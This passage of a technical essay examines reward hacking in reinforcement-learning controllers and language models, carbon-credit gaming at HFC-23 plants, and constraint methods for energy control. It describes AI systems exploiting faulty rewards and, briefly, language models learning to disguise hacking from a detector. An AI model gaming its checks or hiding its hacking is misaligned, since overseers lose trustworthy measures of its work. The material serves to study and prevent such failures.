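Recent measurements come mostly from games, simulated robots and language models. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, 2025) analysed 15,247 training episodes across 15 environments and five learning algorithms. Rewards that matched the true objective more closely led to less reward hacking. The countermeasures reduced its frequency by up to 54.6% in controlled tests, but they were harder to use in practice because tasks change and detectors raise false alarms.

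*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes simulated robots with deliberately faulty rewards. A robot arm was very unlikely to discover the fault through random movements, but once a target lay in the region where the fault was active, a standard algorithm consistently learned to exploit it. A walking robot had a sensor that malfunctioned under hard impacts at speed and added a large bonus to the reward, and training with this bonus made the robot worse at its real task. A factory test can miss a loophole in the same way as the arm's random movements. If the gas boiler is out of service during the trial, the controller will look safe but may exploit the loophole once the boiler is reconnected.

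*SimHack* (2026) predicts when hacking will become widespread in language models that learn tasks with automatic checks, such as mathematics and programming. It defines the onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled attempts exploit the checks. Developers can make the prediction from a few earlier training runs before starting a new one, then choose settings that delay the onset. Nobody seems to have made such predictions for an industrial plant.

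No well-documented case of reward hacking by a learned controller in a working factory appears to have been published. The nearest examples come from simulations and from designers who removed a loophole before using the controller. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for the chilled-water valves that cool a hotel. Its reward penalises energy use above a target but gives no bonus for using less than the target. With such a bonus, a permanently closed valve would earn reward while the rooms overheated. The controller has so far run only in shadow mode, calculating commands that the building doesn't carry out. Ali and colleagues say they haven't yet established any savings.

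An earlier version of the hotel controller learned from a simulator that looked up similar moments in the building's records. Valve opening and energy use rose and fell closely together in the real data, but in the simulator they moved in opposite directions for 26 of 45 units. A controller could therefore have learned that opening a valve saves energy. Ali and colleagues corrected the error and later dropped the simulator.

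*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* formally defines this kind of failure. A simulator is exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the simulator but lower in the real plant. The Darmstadt simulator may be an example, since the learned controller did better than the fixed rules in simulation but worse in the short real test. According to the paper, such reversals are essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large. Even with a short list of policies, there is no general guarantee that an imperfect simulator without reversals exists, whereas for rewards there is a comparable guarantee. A controller can keep the resulting errors below a chosen size by planning only a limited number of steps ahead, but that again makes it worse at managing storage.

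Frequent switching is probably the most common fault of this type in energy control. *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle* (2026), a study of heat pumps, describes rapid, oscillating commands as a known failure of unconstrained RL and argues for treating the number of starts as an objective. But it also found that one family of learning algorithms tends to produce smooth control on its own, so oscillation can come from the training method rather than the reward.

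Several things may explain the lack of industrial cases of reward hacking. Few learned controllers run real plants, and *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from deployment lags behind the algorithms. Many controllers are also too weak to find a loophole. In *Balancing Specialization and Centralization*, Maus, Atamna and Glasmachers (2025) simulated a recycling plant that sorts waste and presses it into bales, and a simple fixed rule scored higher than every trained agent. Blocking impossible actions, such as using a busy press, raised the agents' scores from well below zero to above zero. They warn that rewards without loopholes are notoriously hard to design, but they report no measured case of hacking. Companies that find hacking also have little reason to publish it.

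Controllers in real use often have safeguards outside the reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live trials by Luo and colleagues on the cooling systems of two commercial buildings in 2022. The reward was the negative of the energy used, the same kind of reward that led Loffredo's agents to stop production. But the cooling controller also had to stay within fixed comfort and safety limits, and it returned control to the existing rules when no safe action was available.

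### Staying close to the existing controller

A plant's existing controller is a useful reference point because people already know roughly how well it works. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses it to define hacking. The proxy must have a positive correlation r with the true reward in the situations the existing controller encounters, and a policy optimised for the proxy must do worse on the true reward than that controller. Replacing the electric heater with the boiler is hacking by this definition, but a small missed opportunity isn't.

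Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower limit on the real improvement:

true gain ≥ (1 ÷ r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are in standard deviations, measured under the existing controller. χ² (chi-squared) is zero if the new policy produces the same situations and actions as often as the existing controller, and it grows quickly if the new policy often does things that were rare before. If the existing controller ran the boiler in 1% of hours, spread evenly over all conditions, and the new one runs it all the time, χ² is 99. With a correlation of 0.8, the proxy would then have to improve by about six standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any real gain. If the existing controller never ran the boiler, the formula would give no guarantee.

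In practice, the algorithm maximises the proxy minus a penalty for moving away from the existing policy. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this on the traffic, COVID and insulin simulators that Pan and colleagues used. The table shows the true reward, and numbers closer to zero are better. Traffic and insulin scores are in thousands.

| | Traffic | COVID | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
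| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy with the χ² penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The penalty prevented hacking in all three tasks. It also achieved about 85% of the possible improvement for traffic and insulin, but only 11% for COVID. Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of penalty strengths and used the true reward to pick these best results, which a factory usually can't do. The theory suggests a strength, but calculating it requires the correlation r, which a plant could estimate by measuring the true objective thoroughly for a few weeks under the old controller.

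Many systems keep a new policy close to the old one by penalising only differences between their *actions*, which is easier. In the COVID and insulin tasks, this failed to improve on the existing policy. Slightly reducing an insulin dose looks harmless at each step, but after many steps the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. Turning a boiler down slightly every three minutes could cool a storage tank in the same way. The hotel controller may be prone to this kind of drift because its penalty applies to actions, keeping its valve positions close to those of the policy already installed.

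The biggest drawback is that the new controller may not be able to do much that the old one didn't. If a workstation always leaves all six machines on, its records don't show how well the proxy works when machines are off, and the formula gives no guarantee for any policy that switches them off. Nearly all of the available saving comes from switching machines off. Loffredo's fixed switching rule would be a better starting point because it already does this regularly.

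The researchers in these experiments also had to choose which reward to treat as the true one. In the insulin task, Pan and colleagues treated the patient's costs as the true objective and health risk as the proxy, while Laidlaw and colleagues treated health as the true objective and used a proxy that gave cost too much weight. Staying close to an existing controller limits the harm from a wrong reward, but people still have to decide which outcomes are harmful.

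### Audits that stay out of the reward

Some reward hacking is easy to detect with the right measurement, such as the monthly gas bill in the heating example. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes reward hacking as an everyday practical problem and recommends logging the real measures of success separately from the training reward. For a factory, these might include all fuel purchases, customer complaints, late deliveries and machine starts.

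Ali and colleagues apply the same principle to energy savings, which they want to check "with an instrument the system cannot touch". At a second hotel, they fitted a model only to days when the conventional controls were running, to predict daily energy use from factors such as temperature and humidity. Once a new controller takes over, the estimated saving is the model's prediction minus the metered energy use. Neither the valve controller's reward nor its training data contains this estimate.

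Ali and colleagues calculate that such a check would need about four weeks of data to measure a 10% saving to within half its size, with 68% confidence, and about four months for a 5% saving. The prediction can also be wrong. Its total was within 0.07% of the meter reading over one 46-day period. Over another period, the hotel needed more energy than it had in similar weather the year before, and the prediction was off by 7.85%, which is as large as the whole saving from Loffredo's preferred policy.

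If an audit finds a problem, the designer has to correct the reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) presents a method for doing this and proves that, under certain conditions, the best policy for the corrected reward does at least as well as a reference policy.

An audit measure that is added to the reward is no longer an independent check, because the controller now optimises for it. *SimHack* notes that when developers add a hacking detector to a language model's reward, the model may learn to disguise its hacking. A plant controller can defeat an audit without disguising anything. If the engineer adds the gas meter to the heating reward and the factory can also buy steam from a neighbour, the controller may switch to steam, which neither meter records. The steam invoices would reveal the change, as long as somebody outside the control team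 still reads them.

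## How factories gamed carbon credits

In the best-documented case of an emissions measure distorting production, managers did the optimising rather than a learned controller. From 2006, chemical companies could earn carbon credits by destroying a waste gas. Some plants then appear to have made more of the gas to destroy more of it.

### Credits worth more than the product

The waste gas, HFC-23, forms when a plant makes HCFC-22, a refrigerant that is also a raw material for non-stick plastics. Making 100 kg of HCFC-22 produces about 1.4 to 4 kg of HFC-23, depending on the equipment and how the plant runs it. Plants usually vent the gas unless someone forbids it or pays them to stop. Under the rules of the time, one tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of CO2. An incinerator can destroy nearly all of the gas.

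The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a scheme under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, gave projects in developing countries one credit for each tonne of CO2, or the equivalent in another gas, that they kept out of the atmosphere. Companies in richer countries bought the credits and could then emit more themselves. A credit for a reduction that never happened therefore raised total emissions, even if the plant that sold it had burned all its waste. *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) reports that HFC-23 projects had received 540 million credits by July 2015, about a third of the scheme's total.

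Schneider, Graichen and Stricker warned of the danger in *Submission to the CDM Executive Board on HFC-23 CDM projects* (2004), before the first credits appeared. They estimated that making HCFC-22 cost about $1.70 per kg and that burning the waste HFC-23 cost $0.30 to $0.80 per tonne of CO2 equivalent. At those costs, a company could profit from building a plant just to burn its waste if credits sold for more than roughly $4 each, even if it sold none of the HCFC-22.

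The CDM's executive board later excluded new plants and capped what existing ones could claim:

credits per year = 11,700 × tonnes of HCFC-22 (up to a cap) × waste ratio (up to a cap)

The waste ratio is the amount of HFC-23 divided by the amount of HCFC-22. A plant's output cap was its highest annual output between 2000 and 2004. Its ratio cap was its lowest annual ratio in those years or 3%, whichever was lower. China, where most of the plants were, also took 65% of the credit revenue in tax. At a ratio of 3%, each kilogram of HCFC-22 then brought in the following amounts, before the 10 to 30 cents it cost to burn the waste:

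| Price of a credit | Credit revenue per kg of HCFC-22 | After China's tax |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | $1.05 | $0.37 |
| $5 | $1.76 | $0.61 |
| $10 | $3.51 | $1.23 |
| $20 | $7.02 | $2.46 |

Credit prices peaked above €24 in 2008, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*. The plant could also sell the HCFC-22, so credits could change its decisions even when they were worth much less than the product.

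The formula gives no extra credits for a ratio above the cap, but it gives fewer for a ratio below it. If a plant with an output cap of 10,000 tonnes and a ratio cap of 3% improves its process and reaches 2%, it makes 100 tonnes less HFC-23 and loses 1.17 million credits. At $10 each, those credits are worth $4.1 million after tax. Even if all of that waste became HCFC-22 instead, the extra product would be worth only about $170,000. The plant therefore profits most by keeping its ratio at the cap and producing at least up to the output cap every year.

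### Evidence from the plants' own reports

Many plants appear to have gamed the credit scheme. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not earn credits, and that the scheme's rules seemed to be the main influence on their HCFC-22 output.

*Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a request by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch to change the rules, gives similar evidence from individual plants. Two of about 160 monitoring reports covered periods when a plant had already reached its output cap and could earn no more credits. Both plants had much lower waste ratios in those periods. According to the CDM Methodologies Panel's *Note on AM0001 "Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams"*, one averaged 1.1% over five months while making a normal amount of HCFC-22. Its lowest annual ratio before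 the scheme was 1.64%.

Eleven other plants kept their ratios at or just above their caps, although most plants' ratios had varied far more before the scheme. Output also tracked the crediting rules. One plant made 15 to 20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a day until it reached its output cap, then slowed down or stopped until 1 May, when its next crediting year began.

Some of this has innocent explanations. A plant has to close for maintenance at some point, and closing is cheapest in the weeks after it reaches its cap. The waste ratio also depends on how hard the plant is running and how old its catalyst is. In 14 of 19 plants, output peaked in the last year that counted towards the cap. Managers may have been inflating the cap, since companies knew about the scheme by then, but demand for HCFC-22 was also growing quickly. These points come from the UN's own review, the CDM Executive Board's *Executive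 summary of Methodology Panel Report on HFC-23 Issues (AM0001)*, which concluded that the campaigners were right about specific plants but that other plants behaved differently.

The review also noted that nothing stopped operators from measuring the HFC-23 concentration several times and choosing the result they preferred. Some of the steady ratios may therefore reflect selective measurement rather than changes to the process.

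The waste ratios are better evidence of gaming than the shutdowns. Maintenance can explain why a plant stops, but not why a running plant makes less waste as soon as waste stops earning money. However, only two plants provide that comparison.

### Russian plants without caps

Russia provides a clearer test because the rules changed while the plants were running. Its projects were part of Joint Implementation, a similar scheme for countries with their own Kyoto targets. Two sites each made HCFC-22 and sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), and earned credits for burning waste HFC-23 and waste SF6. SF6 is used in electrical equipment, and each tonne counted as 23,900 tonnes of CO2.

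Two of the three projects at first used the CDM's capped formula. In June 2011 they adopted new plans, backdated to January 2010, that removed the caps, so every additional tonne of waste earned credits. *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) reports that waste of both gases rose abruptly in the second quarter of 2011 to unprecedented levels. The third project, which covered SF6 at the HaloPolymer plant in Perm, never had caps. Its waste SF6 rose from 2% of useful SF6 before crediting to 16.9% between 2008 and 2010, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*.

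The evidence for gaming is that waste increased at all four production plants just when additional waste began to earn credits. Most of the increase came from producing more waste per unit of output, whereas growing demand would have raised output. Making purer SF6 can create more waste, but customer demand for purer SF6 wouldn't explain why HFC-23 rose at the same time.

False reporting could explain some of the extra waste. The Perm project was developed in 2011 and 2012 but claimed credits back to 2008, so either its managers expected credits years in advance or the early figures are unreliable. The other two projects sometimes reported burning more HFC-23 than they had generated. The two SF6 projects claimed to avoid 93 to 199 tonnes of emissions a year, but before they began, Russia's national inventory listed SF6 emissions of only 28 to 53 tonnes a year for the whole country. If some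 of the waste was never produced, the credits for it still didn't represent real reductions.

Kollmuss and colleagues estimate that the plants received 28 to 33 million credits too many, or 66 to 79% of those issued for periods without caps. External auditors didn't prevent this. The original project documents stated that the sites already burned some of their HFC-23, but the revised documents stated that they had burned none. A different auditing firm confirmed each version. The companies did not respond to requests for comment, according to Scientific American.

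Russia had little reason to object. It had to give up one of its own emission allowances for each credit, but the collapse of Soviet industry had already made its Kyoto target easy to meet (Yeo, 2015, *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme*).

### Did the credits exceed the real reductions?

Gaming at some plants doesn't prove that the CDM issued more HFC-23 credits overall than the emission reductions justified, because the caps also left some real reductions uncredited. For example, if a plant would have increased its output anyway as demand grew, it had to burn the extra waste without earning credits for it.

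Munnings and colleagues compared the two effects at 12 plants, 11 of them in China, from 2006 to 2013. The answer depends on how much HFC-23 the plants would have emitted without the scheme, so they tried three assumptions. These are their results for the rules as the CDM actually applied them:

| Assumed emissions without the scheme | Credited but not real (tonnes of HFC-23) | Real but not credited (tonnes of HFC-23) | Net effect (million tonnes of CO2 equivalent) |
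|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11,484 | 3,507 | +118 |
| Intermediate | 5,926 | 5,941 | about 0 |
| High | 187 | 34,187 | −503 |

The paper's most likely estimate is a net effect near zero, which would mean that the credits matched real reductions on average, as intended. Its estimates range from 147 million tonnes of additional emissions to 555 million tonnes of additional reductions, but the 555 million figure describes an ideal scheme in which nobody games the rules.

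The range is wide because nobody can observe what the plants would have done without the scheme. The low case assumes they would gradually have installed incinerators anyway, although Munnings and colleagues know of no plant in a developing country that did so outside the scheme. The high case takes a growth forecast for all developing countries, which includes factories not yet built, and applies it to 12 existing plants. The intermediate case relies on one expert's view of how much a single plant might grow, and doesn't account for a fall in waste ratios like the one at the two plants that temporarily couldn't earn credits. A net effect near zero is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that particular plants responded to the rules.

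### Repairs and what the atmosphere showed

The CDM's board suspended the crediting method in 2010, and a later version lowered the cap on the ratio of HFC-23 waste to HCFC-22 output to 1%. Plants can hardly get below that without burning the gas, so they no longer lose credits by reducing waste in the process. But they still have an incentive to make more HCFC-22, because each kilogram earns $1.17 before tax at $10 per credit. Carbon Market Watch had proposed a cap of 0.2%, which would cut this to 23 cents. It calculated that a plant that already had an incinerator would still profit from burning the waste at $1 per credit.

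In *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (2011), a reply to Schneider, Calel argues that a better formula isn't enough. Suppose a company starts making a product only because it expects credits for cleaning up the waste. The board would prefer that the company had never started. But once the plant is running, the company will vent the waste if the board refuses credits, so the board does less harm by issuing them. The company knows this and ignores any threat to refuse. Calel concludes that the board needs a way to commit itself in advance, or that governments should pay for the incinerators directly.

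The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 550/2011* (2011) banned HFC-23 credits from the European Union (EU) carbon market starting in 2013, apart from a short transition period. The Commission argued that the high returns encouraged plants to make as much HCFC-22 as the rules allowed. Munnings and colleagues objected that over-crediting alone doesn't justify such a ban, and warned that plants might go back to venting HFC-23 once the money stopped.

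Atmospheric measurements later showed that a great deal of HFC-23 was still escaping. Emissions reached a record in 2017, while China was reporting that it destroyed 98% of its HFC-23, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Emissions of one of the worst greenhouse gases*. *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026), by TEAP, the expert panel that advises countries on the ozone treaty, estimates from atmospheric measurements that emissions were about 14,000 tonnes a year from 2022 to 2024. Countries' reports and other known sources account for only 1,500 to 3,500 tonnes of that. The difference equals roughly half of all the HFC-23 that countries reported generating as a by-product.

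These measurements provide a check that no plant can influence by choosing which data to submit. They don't show who is responsible for the emissions or whether ending the credits caused them. Plants may be venting gas that they report as destroyed, or the gas may come from unreported production or other unreported sources.

### China's carbon market

China's national carbon market now allocates allowances based on both emissions and output. It covered 3,378 emitters in 2025, including 232 in steel, 962 in cement and 97 in aluminium, according to Xinhua's *China's national carbon market maintains stable operation in 2025* (2026). Each needs enough allowances to cover its emissions. For 2024, the government gave these three industries exactly as many allowances as their verified emissions, so cutting emissions earned them nothing. For 2025 and 2026, the number depends on emissions intensity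 and rises with output, according to the Dalian Institute of Chemical Physics' market review, *2025年全国碳市场交易数据分析及各季度运行报告* (2026).

Suppose a steelworks emits 2.0 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel and receives 1.8 allowances for each tonne it makes. At the average 2025 price of about 62 yuan per allowance, it pays 12 yuan per tonne of steel to cover the shortfall. If it cleans up its process, it saves 62 yuan for each tonne of CO2 avoided. But if it makes one tonne less steel, it avoids 2.0 tonnes of CO2 and loses 1.8 allowances, so it saves only 12 yuan, or 6 yuan per tonne of CO2. A steelworks that emits only 1.7 tonnes per tonne of steel gains a surplus allowance with every ten tonnes it makes, so it earns more from the carbon market by producing more.

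This may be deliberate, since a country may want cleaner steel without making less of it. The rule can therefore work as intended while total emissions rise.

Gaming in this market has so far involved false data. In March 2022, China's environment ministry disclosed negligence and fraud by four consultancies that checked power companies' emissions, according to S&P Global (2022). Reuters reported that the charges included forging test reports and making false coal samples. A power station's calculated emissions depend on the carbon content of its coal, so a false sample can lower the figure without any change at the plant.

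Under the 2021 rules, the maximum fine for false reporting was only 30,000 yuan, according to Sustainable Investor. One company in Anhui province had to pay 20,000 yuan, according to Climate Cooperation China. At the market's average price up to the end of 2023, about 57 yuan per tonne, the maximum fine would have bought allowances for about 530 tonnes of CO2, which a 600-megawatt coal unit emits in about an hour. A later regulation raised the penalties for fabricated data, according to Xue's *China strengthens state control on carbon emissions trading*. Fines for a different offence, failing to hand over enough allowances, can now be very large. One company in Ningxia had to pay 424 million yuan, according to Dialogue Earth's *China issues huge carbon market fine* (2026).

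### From managers to controllers

The HFC-23 formula rewarded factories for the amount of waste they destroyed instead of the amount they emitted. An automatic controller maximising the same reward would go wrong in the same way, because the most profitable policy would be the same. An engineer would repeat the mistake by rewarding a furnace controller for each kilowatt-hour of waste heat it recovers, since the controller could burn more fuel to have more heat to recover. Rewarding low fuel use for the same output avoids this.

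Rewards for savings against a baseline need similar care. If a factory recalculates the baseline each year from the controller's own energy use, wasting energy this year makes next year's savings look larger. A controller with a long enough planning horizon could learn to do this. The baseline should come from a period or plant the controller can't affect.

Engineers can also look for the patterns that exposed gaming at the chemical plants. A waste ratio that always sits exactly at a limit is as suspicious in a controller's log as in a plant's monitoring report. But comparing behaviour with and without payment works differently for a controller, because a manager who learns that credits have run out can change the process the same day, while a trained controller keeps following its policy unless its inputs include that information or someone retrains it.

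Unlike most plant controllers, companies can raise their emissions before a scheme starts, seek weaker rules, hire a lenient auditor or forge a coal sample. Fines deter companies if they expect to get caught and the fine exceeds the gain. A fine on the company has no effect on a controller unless an engineer includes the cost in its reward or limits its actions.

Managers may also hold back for reasons that don't apply to a controller. Three of the CDM plants let their waste ratios fall below the cap at times, although this lost them credits. Carbon Market Watch suggests that their operators either hadn't noticed the incentive or didn't want to increase emissions for money. Designers would have to build that kind of restraint into a controller.

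## Replacing weights with limits or a set of policies

A manager may not know how many kilowatt-hours a lost part is worth, but usually knows how many parts customers have ordered or what CO2 limit the company has promised to meet. The controller can then treat one of these figures as a constraint and optimise the other goal. The other way to avoid choosing a weight in advance is to train many policies with different trade-offs and let people pick one after seeing the results.

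### A cap on emissions or a floor under output

A plant could ask for the most output within an emissions cap, or for the least emissions while filling its orders. The two requests lead to the same behaviour only at one level of demand. Suppose a plant emits 2 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of product and has a cap of 200 tonnes of CO2 a month:

| Orders | Most output within the cap | Least emissions while filling orders |
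|---|---|---|
| 80 t | Makes 100 t, emits 200 t | Makes 80 t, emits 160 t |
| 100 t | Makes 100 t, emits 200 t | Makes 100 t, emits 200 t |
| 120 t | Makes 100 t, emits 200 t | Makes 120 t, emits 240 t |

In a quiet month, the capped controller makes 20 tonnes of goods that nobody ordered. Counting only ordered goods as output would prevent this, but saving energy would still not raise the controller's reward once emissions were below the cap. The order-filling controller always saves as much energy as it can, but nothing limits its emissions in a busy month.

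Filling orders is probably the better objective for day-to-day control. Plant operators know the day's orders, while a carbon cap usually covers a year and sets no daily limit. A controller with an annual cap would have to track how much of it remains and plan months ahead to avoid using it up before the year ends. Managers can handle the annual cap more easily when they decide which orders to accept.

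Limits can also select compromises that a weighted sum misses. In the earlier example of a plant with three policies, the compromise scored 0.45 on both goals, and no choice of weights would select it. Requiring a low-emissions score of at least 0.4 rules out full production, leaving the compromise and a shutdown, and the compromise gives more output.

### How an algorithm finds the price of a limit

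RL maximises a sum of rewards and has no built-in way to respect a limit on a total. The usual solution is the *Lagrangian*, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange. If Y is a policy's output, E its emissions and C the cap, then

L = Y − λ(E − C)

The *multiplier* λ (lambda) can't be negative. Imagine an opponent who chooses λ to make L as small as possible. If a policy emits more than C, the opponent can raise λ and push L down without limit. If it emits less, the opponent's best choice is λ = 0, which leaves L equal to Y. The best policy against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest output among those that respect the cap.

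For any fixed λ, the term λC is the same for every policy, so maximising L is the same as maximising Y − λE, an ordinary weighted sum. But the algorithm also changes the weight as it learns. L falls by E − C for each unit that λ rises, so the algorithm plays the opponent's part by repeatedly applying the rule

new λ = λ + η(E − C), or zero if that is negative

Here η (eta) is a small step size. The multiplier rises while emissions exceed the cap and falls while they are below it.

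Suppose that a plant making q tonnes of product earns a profit of 100q − 0.5q² euros, emits q tonnes of CO2 and has a cap of 60 tonnes. With profit in place of output, λ is in euros per tonne of CO2, and the best production level for a given λ is 100 − λ. Starting from zero with η at 0.5, the rule gives:

| Round | λ (€ per tonne) | Emissions | Excess over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 t | 40 t |
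| 2 | 20 | 80 t | 20 t |
| 3 | 30 | 70 t | 10 t |
| 4 | 35 | 65 t | 5 t |
| Eventually | 40 | 60 t | 0 |

The algorithm has found a carbon price of €40 per tonne, at which the plant would emit 60 tonnes even without a cap. This price is also the cap's marginal cost, since permission to emit a 61st tonne would raise profit by just under €40.

With a step size η of 2, the price in this example would alternate forever between €0 and €80, and emissions between 100 and 20 tonnes.

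A slightly stricter cap can imply a much higher carbon price. To save 7% of its energy, the car-parts workstation could alternate between leaving everything on and using the policy trained at φ = 0.97, losing one part for every 2.8 kWh saved. To save 9%, it would have to mix that policy with the one trained at 0.94, and each additional lost part would save only 0.45 kWh. At the prices assumed earlier (€5 of profit per part, €0.15 per kWh and 0.4 kg of CO2 per kWh), the implied carbon price rises from about €4,100 to about €28,000 per tonne. Managers who approve a 9% target should see the implied price first, which a Lagrangian algorithm calculates.

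The method has two weaknesses. First, it limits the average total over many runs rather than every hour of every run. That suits CO2, but not a furnace temperature that must never exceed its maximum. Second, like the weighted sum, it can miss a compromise policy. In the plant with three policies, either full production or shutdown scores higher than the compromise at every value of λ, so the algorithm would end up switching between those two and meet the limit only on average.

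### A heat pump with soft and hard limits

Liebeskind and colleagues tested how much the choice between a weight and a limit matters. They simulated a house in Brussels with underfloor heating and a 15 kW heat pump, whose power a controller set every 15 minutes. The controller had to use little electricity while keeping the temperature within a comfort band around 22.5 °C, which was wider when people were out. Comfort corresponds to production output here, and electricity use to emissions.

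With a *soft* limit, the controller minimises energy plus a weight w times the comfort violation, measured in kelvin-hours. Liebeskind and colleagues tried twelve weights from 0.02 to 2 with an MPC planner and two RL methods, SAC and DDPG. They tuned the training settings separately for each RL method at each weight, then trained every chosen configuration five times. A *hard* limit requires zero violation. For this, the RL methods used a Lagrangian whose multiplier could rise to 100, and MPC used a fixed weight of 1,000.

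The table shows averages over three two-week tests outside summer:

| Controller | Energy (kWh per m²) | Comfort violation (kelvin-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| MPC, soft, w = 2 | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| SAC, soft, w = 2 | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| DDPG, soft, w = 2 | 2.13 | 14.3 |
| MPC, hard | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| SAC, hard | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| DDPG, hard | 2.76 | 12.7 |
| SAC, soft, w = 100 | 3.10 | 3.8 |
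| DDPG, soft, w = 100 | 2.83 | 5.2 |

MPC used 7% more energy with the hard limit than with the soft limit at w = 2, and RL used about 30% more. The hard limit reduced the comfort violation by 33% in MPC, 43% in SAC and 11% in DDPG.

At the lowest weights, the best score came from not heating at all, the same failure as the workstation with every machine off. The violation was then 2,390 kelvin-hours, equivalent to being 7 degrees outside the comfort band around the clock for two weeks. Between weights of about 0.05 and 0.4, energy use rose steeply and comfort improved quickly, with each additional kelvin-hour avoided taking at most 0.003 kWh per square metre. Above 0.4, further improvements in comfort took much more energy. Between w = 2 and the hard limit, avoiding one more kelvin-hour took 0.07 kWh per square metre for MPC, 0.13 for SAC and 0.39 for DDPG.

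None of the hard-limited controllers kept the house within the band all the time. This was impossible because a test could begin with the house already too cold or too warm, and the heat pump couldn't cool it. The violation was therefore always above zero, so the update rule could only raise the multiplier, which reached its ceiling of 100 in all ten RL runs. The "hard" limit was in effect a manually chosen weight, set through the ceiling, and it was fifty times the largest weight in the soft tests.

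Liebeskind and colleagues conclude that the formulation and the weight affect energy use more than the algorithm does. This holds at w = 2, where the three algorithms differed by at most 2% in energy, but their table shows a much larger difference under strict limits. SAC and DDPG with a weight of 100 used 35% and 23% more energy than the hard-limited MPC, for about the same comfort. The different weights don't explain this, because MPC's energy use changed by only 0.7% between weights of 100 and 1,000. MPC had more information, including exact forecasts of the heat given off by people and appliances, and learning may also be harder when one term is much larger than the other. Part of the 30% increase is therefore probably due to the RL methods performing poorly with a very large weight, rather than to the extra energy needed for comfort.

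The choice of algorithm can also appear to matter a great deal when researchers don't vary the weight. Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, trained two RL methods with the same form of weighted reward on a simulated eight-zone building in Morocco. SAC used 27.6% less energy than fixed rules, but at least one zone was outside its comfort range 37.8% of the time. PPO used only 2.4% less energy but reduced that share to 15.4%, compared with 46.6% under the fixed rules. In the heat pump results, the same small weight led different algorithms to very different balances, but each algorithm could reach nearly the same balances at some weight. SAC and PPO may simply have reached different points on a similar frontier.

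Ziadi and colleagues checked the comfort limit after training instead of building it into the reward. They estimated how fast the building's temperatures can change and how strongly the PPO policy reacts, and calculated that a zone inside the comfort range would stay inside it. But under PPO, temperatures were outside that range 15.4% of the time in the simulated year, so the guarantee can't cover all of that year's conditions.

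### When the cap and the order book conflict

If a factory has orders for 120 tonnes but its emissions cap allows it to produce only 100, no policy can meet both limits, which is the same problem as in the house that starts too cold. Both multipliers therefore rise until they reach their ceilings.

The ceilings then determine which limit the controller breaks. Suppose the ceilings are 100 per tonne of unfilled orders and 100 per tonne of CO2 over the cap. Once emissions reach the cap, making another tonne of product avoids a penalty of 100 but emits two tonnes of CO2, which adds a penalty of 200. The controller therefore stops at the cap and leaves 20 tonnes of orders unfilled. If the ceiling for orders is 300 instead, the controller fills every order and exceeds the cap by 40 tonnes. An engineer may have chosen both ceilings only to keep the training stable.

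It is better to decide in advance which limit can be broken and at what price. A company might be able to buy allowances for excess emissions or pay a subcontractor to make the missing product. These prices can serve as penalties that apply only when a limit is broken. In the plant with a cap of 60 tonnes, any penalty above €40 per tonne of excess keeps emissions at exactly 60, because no further tonne earns more than €40. If the plant can't meet the cap, the same penalty becomes a weight with a known meaning. Control engineers call this kind of penalty an *exact penalty*, and the weight of 1,000 in the heat-pump planner is an example.

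Limits should also allow for chance events. A requirement that no order is ever late is impossible to meet if machines break down at random, so its multiplier will rise to its maximum, as it did for the heat pump. A limit of 1% late orders may be achievable, and the multiplier can then settle at a useful value. Liebeskind and colleagues point out that a looser limit is a different requirement, so the people responsible for it should approve the change. Engineers can first train a controller only to minimise late orders, to find out how low the rate can go.

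### Limits in real buildings

The best-documented use of limits with a learned controller on real equipment is still an early one, the cooling trials mentioned above. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane tested a system called BCOOLER on the machines that chill water for air conditioning at two sites, a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. BCOOLER aimed to reduce energy use and treated everything else that mattered as a limit.

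BCOOLER used neither weights nor multipliers. Every five minutes, it generated 100,000 possible combinations of settings that respected the fixed limits on each setting. A group of neural networks predicted the energy use of each combination, along with 24 other quantities that had to stay within limits. BCOOLER discarded a combination if

predicted value + α × disagreement between the networks > limit

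and usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, again allowing for uncertainty. Suppose that chilled water must stay below 7 °C and the networks predict 6.8 °C but disagree by 0.3 °C. With α at 1, the total is 7.1 °C and BCOOLER rejects the settings.

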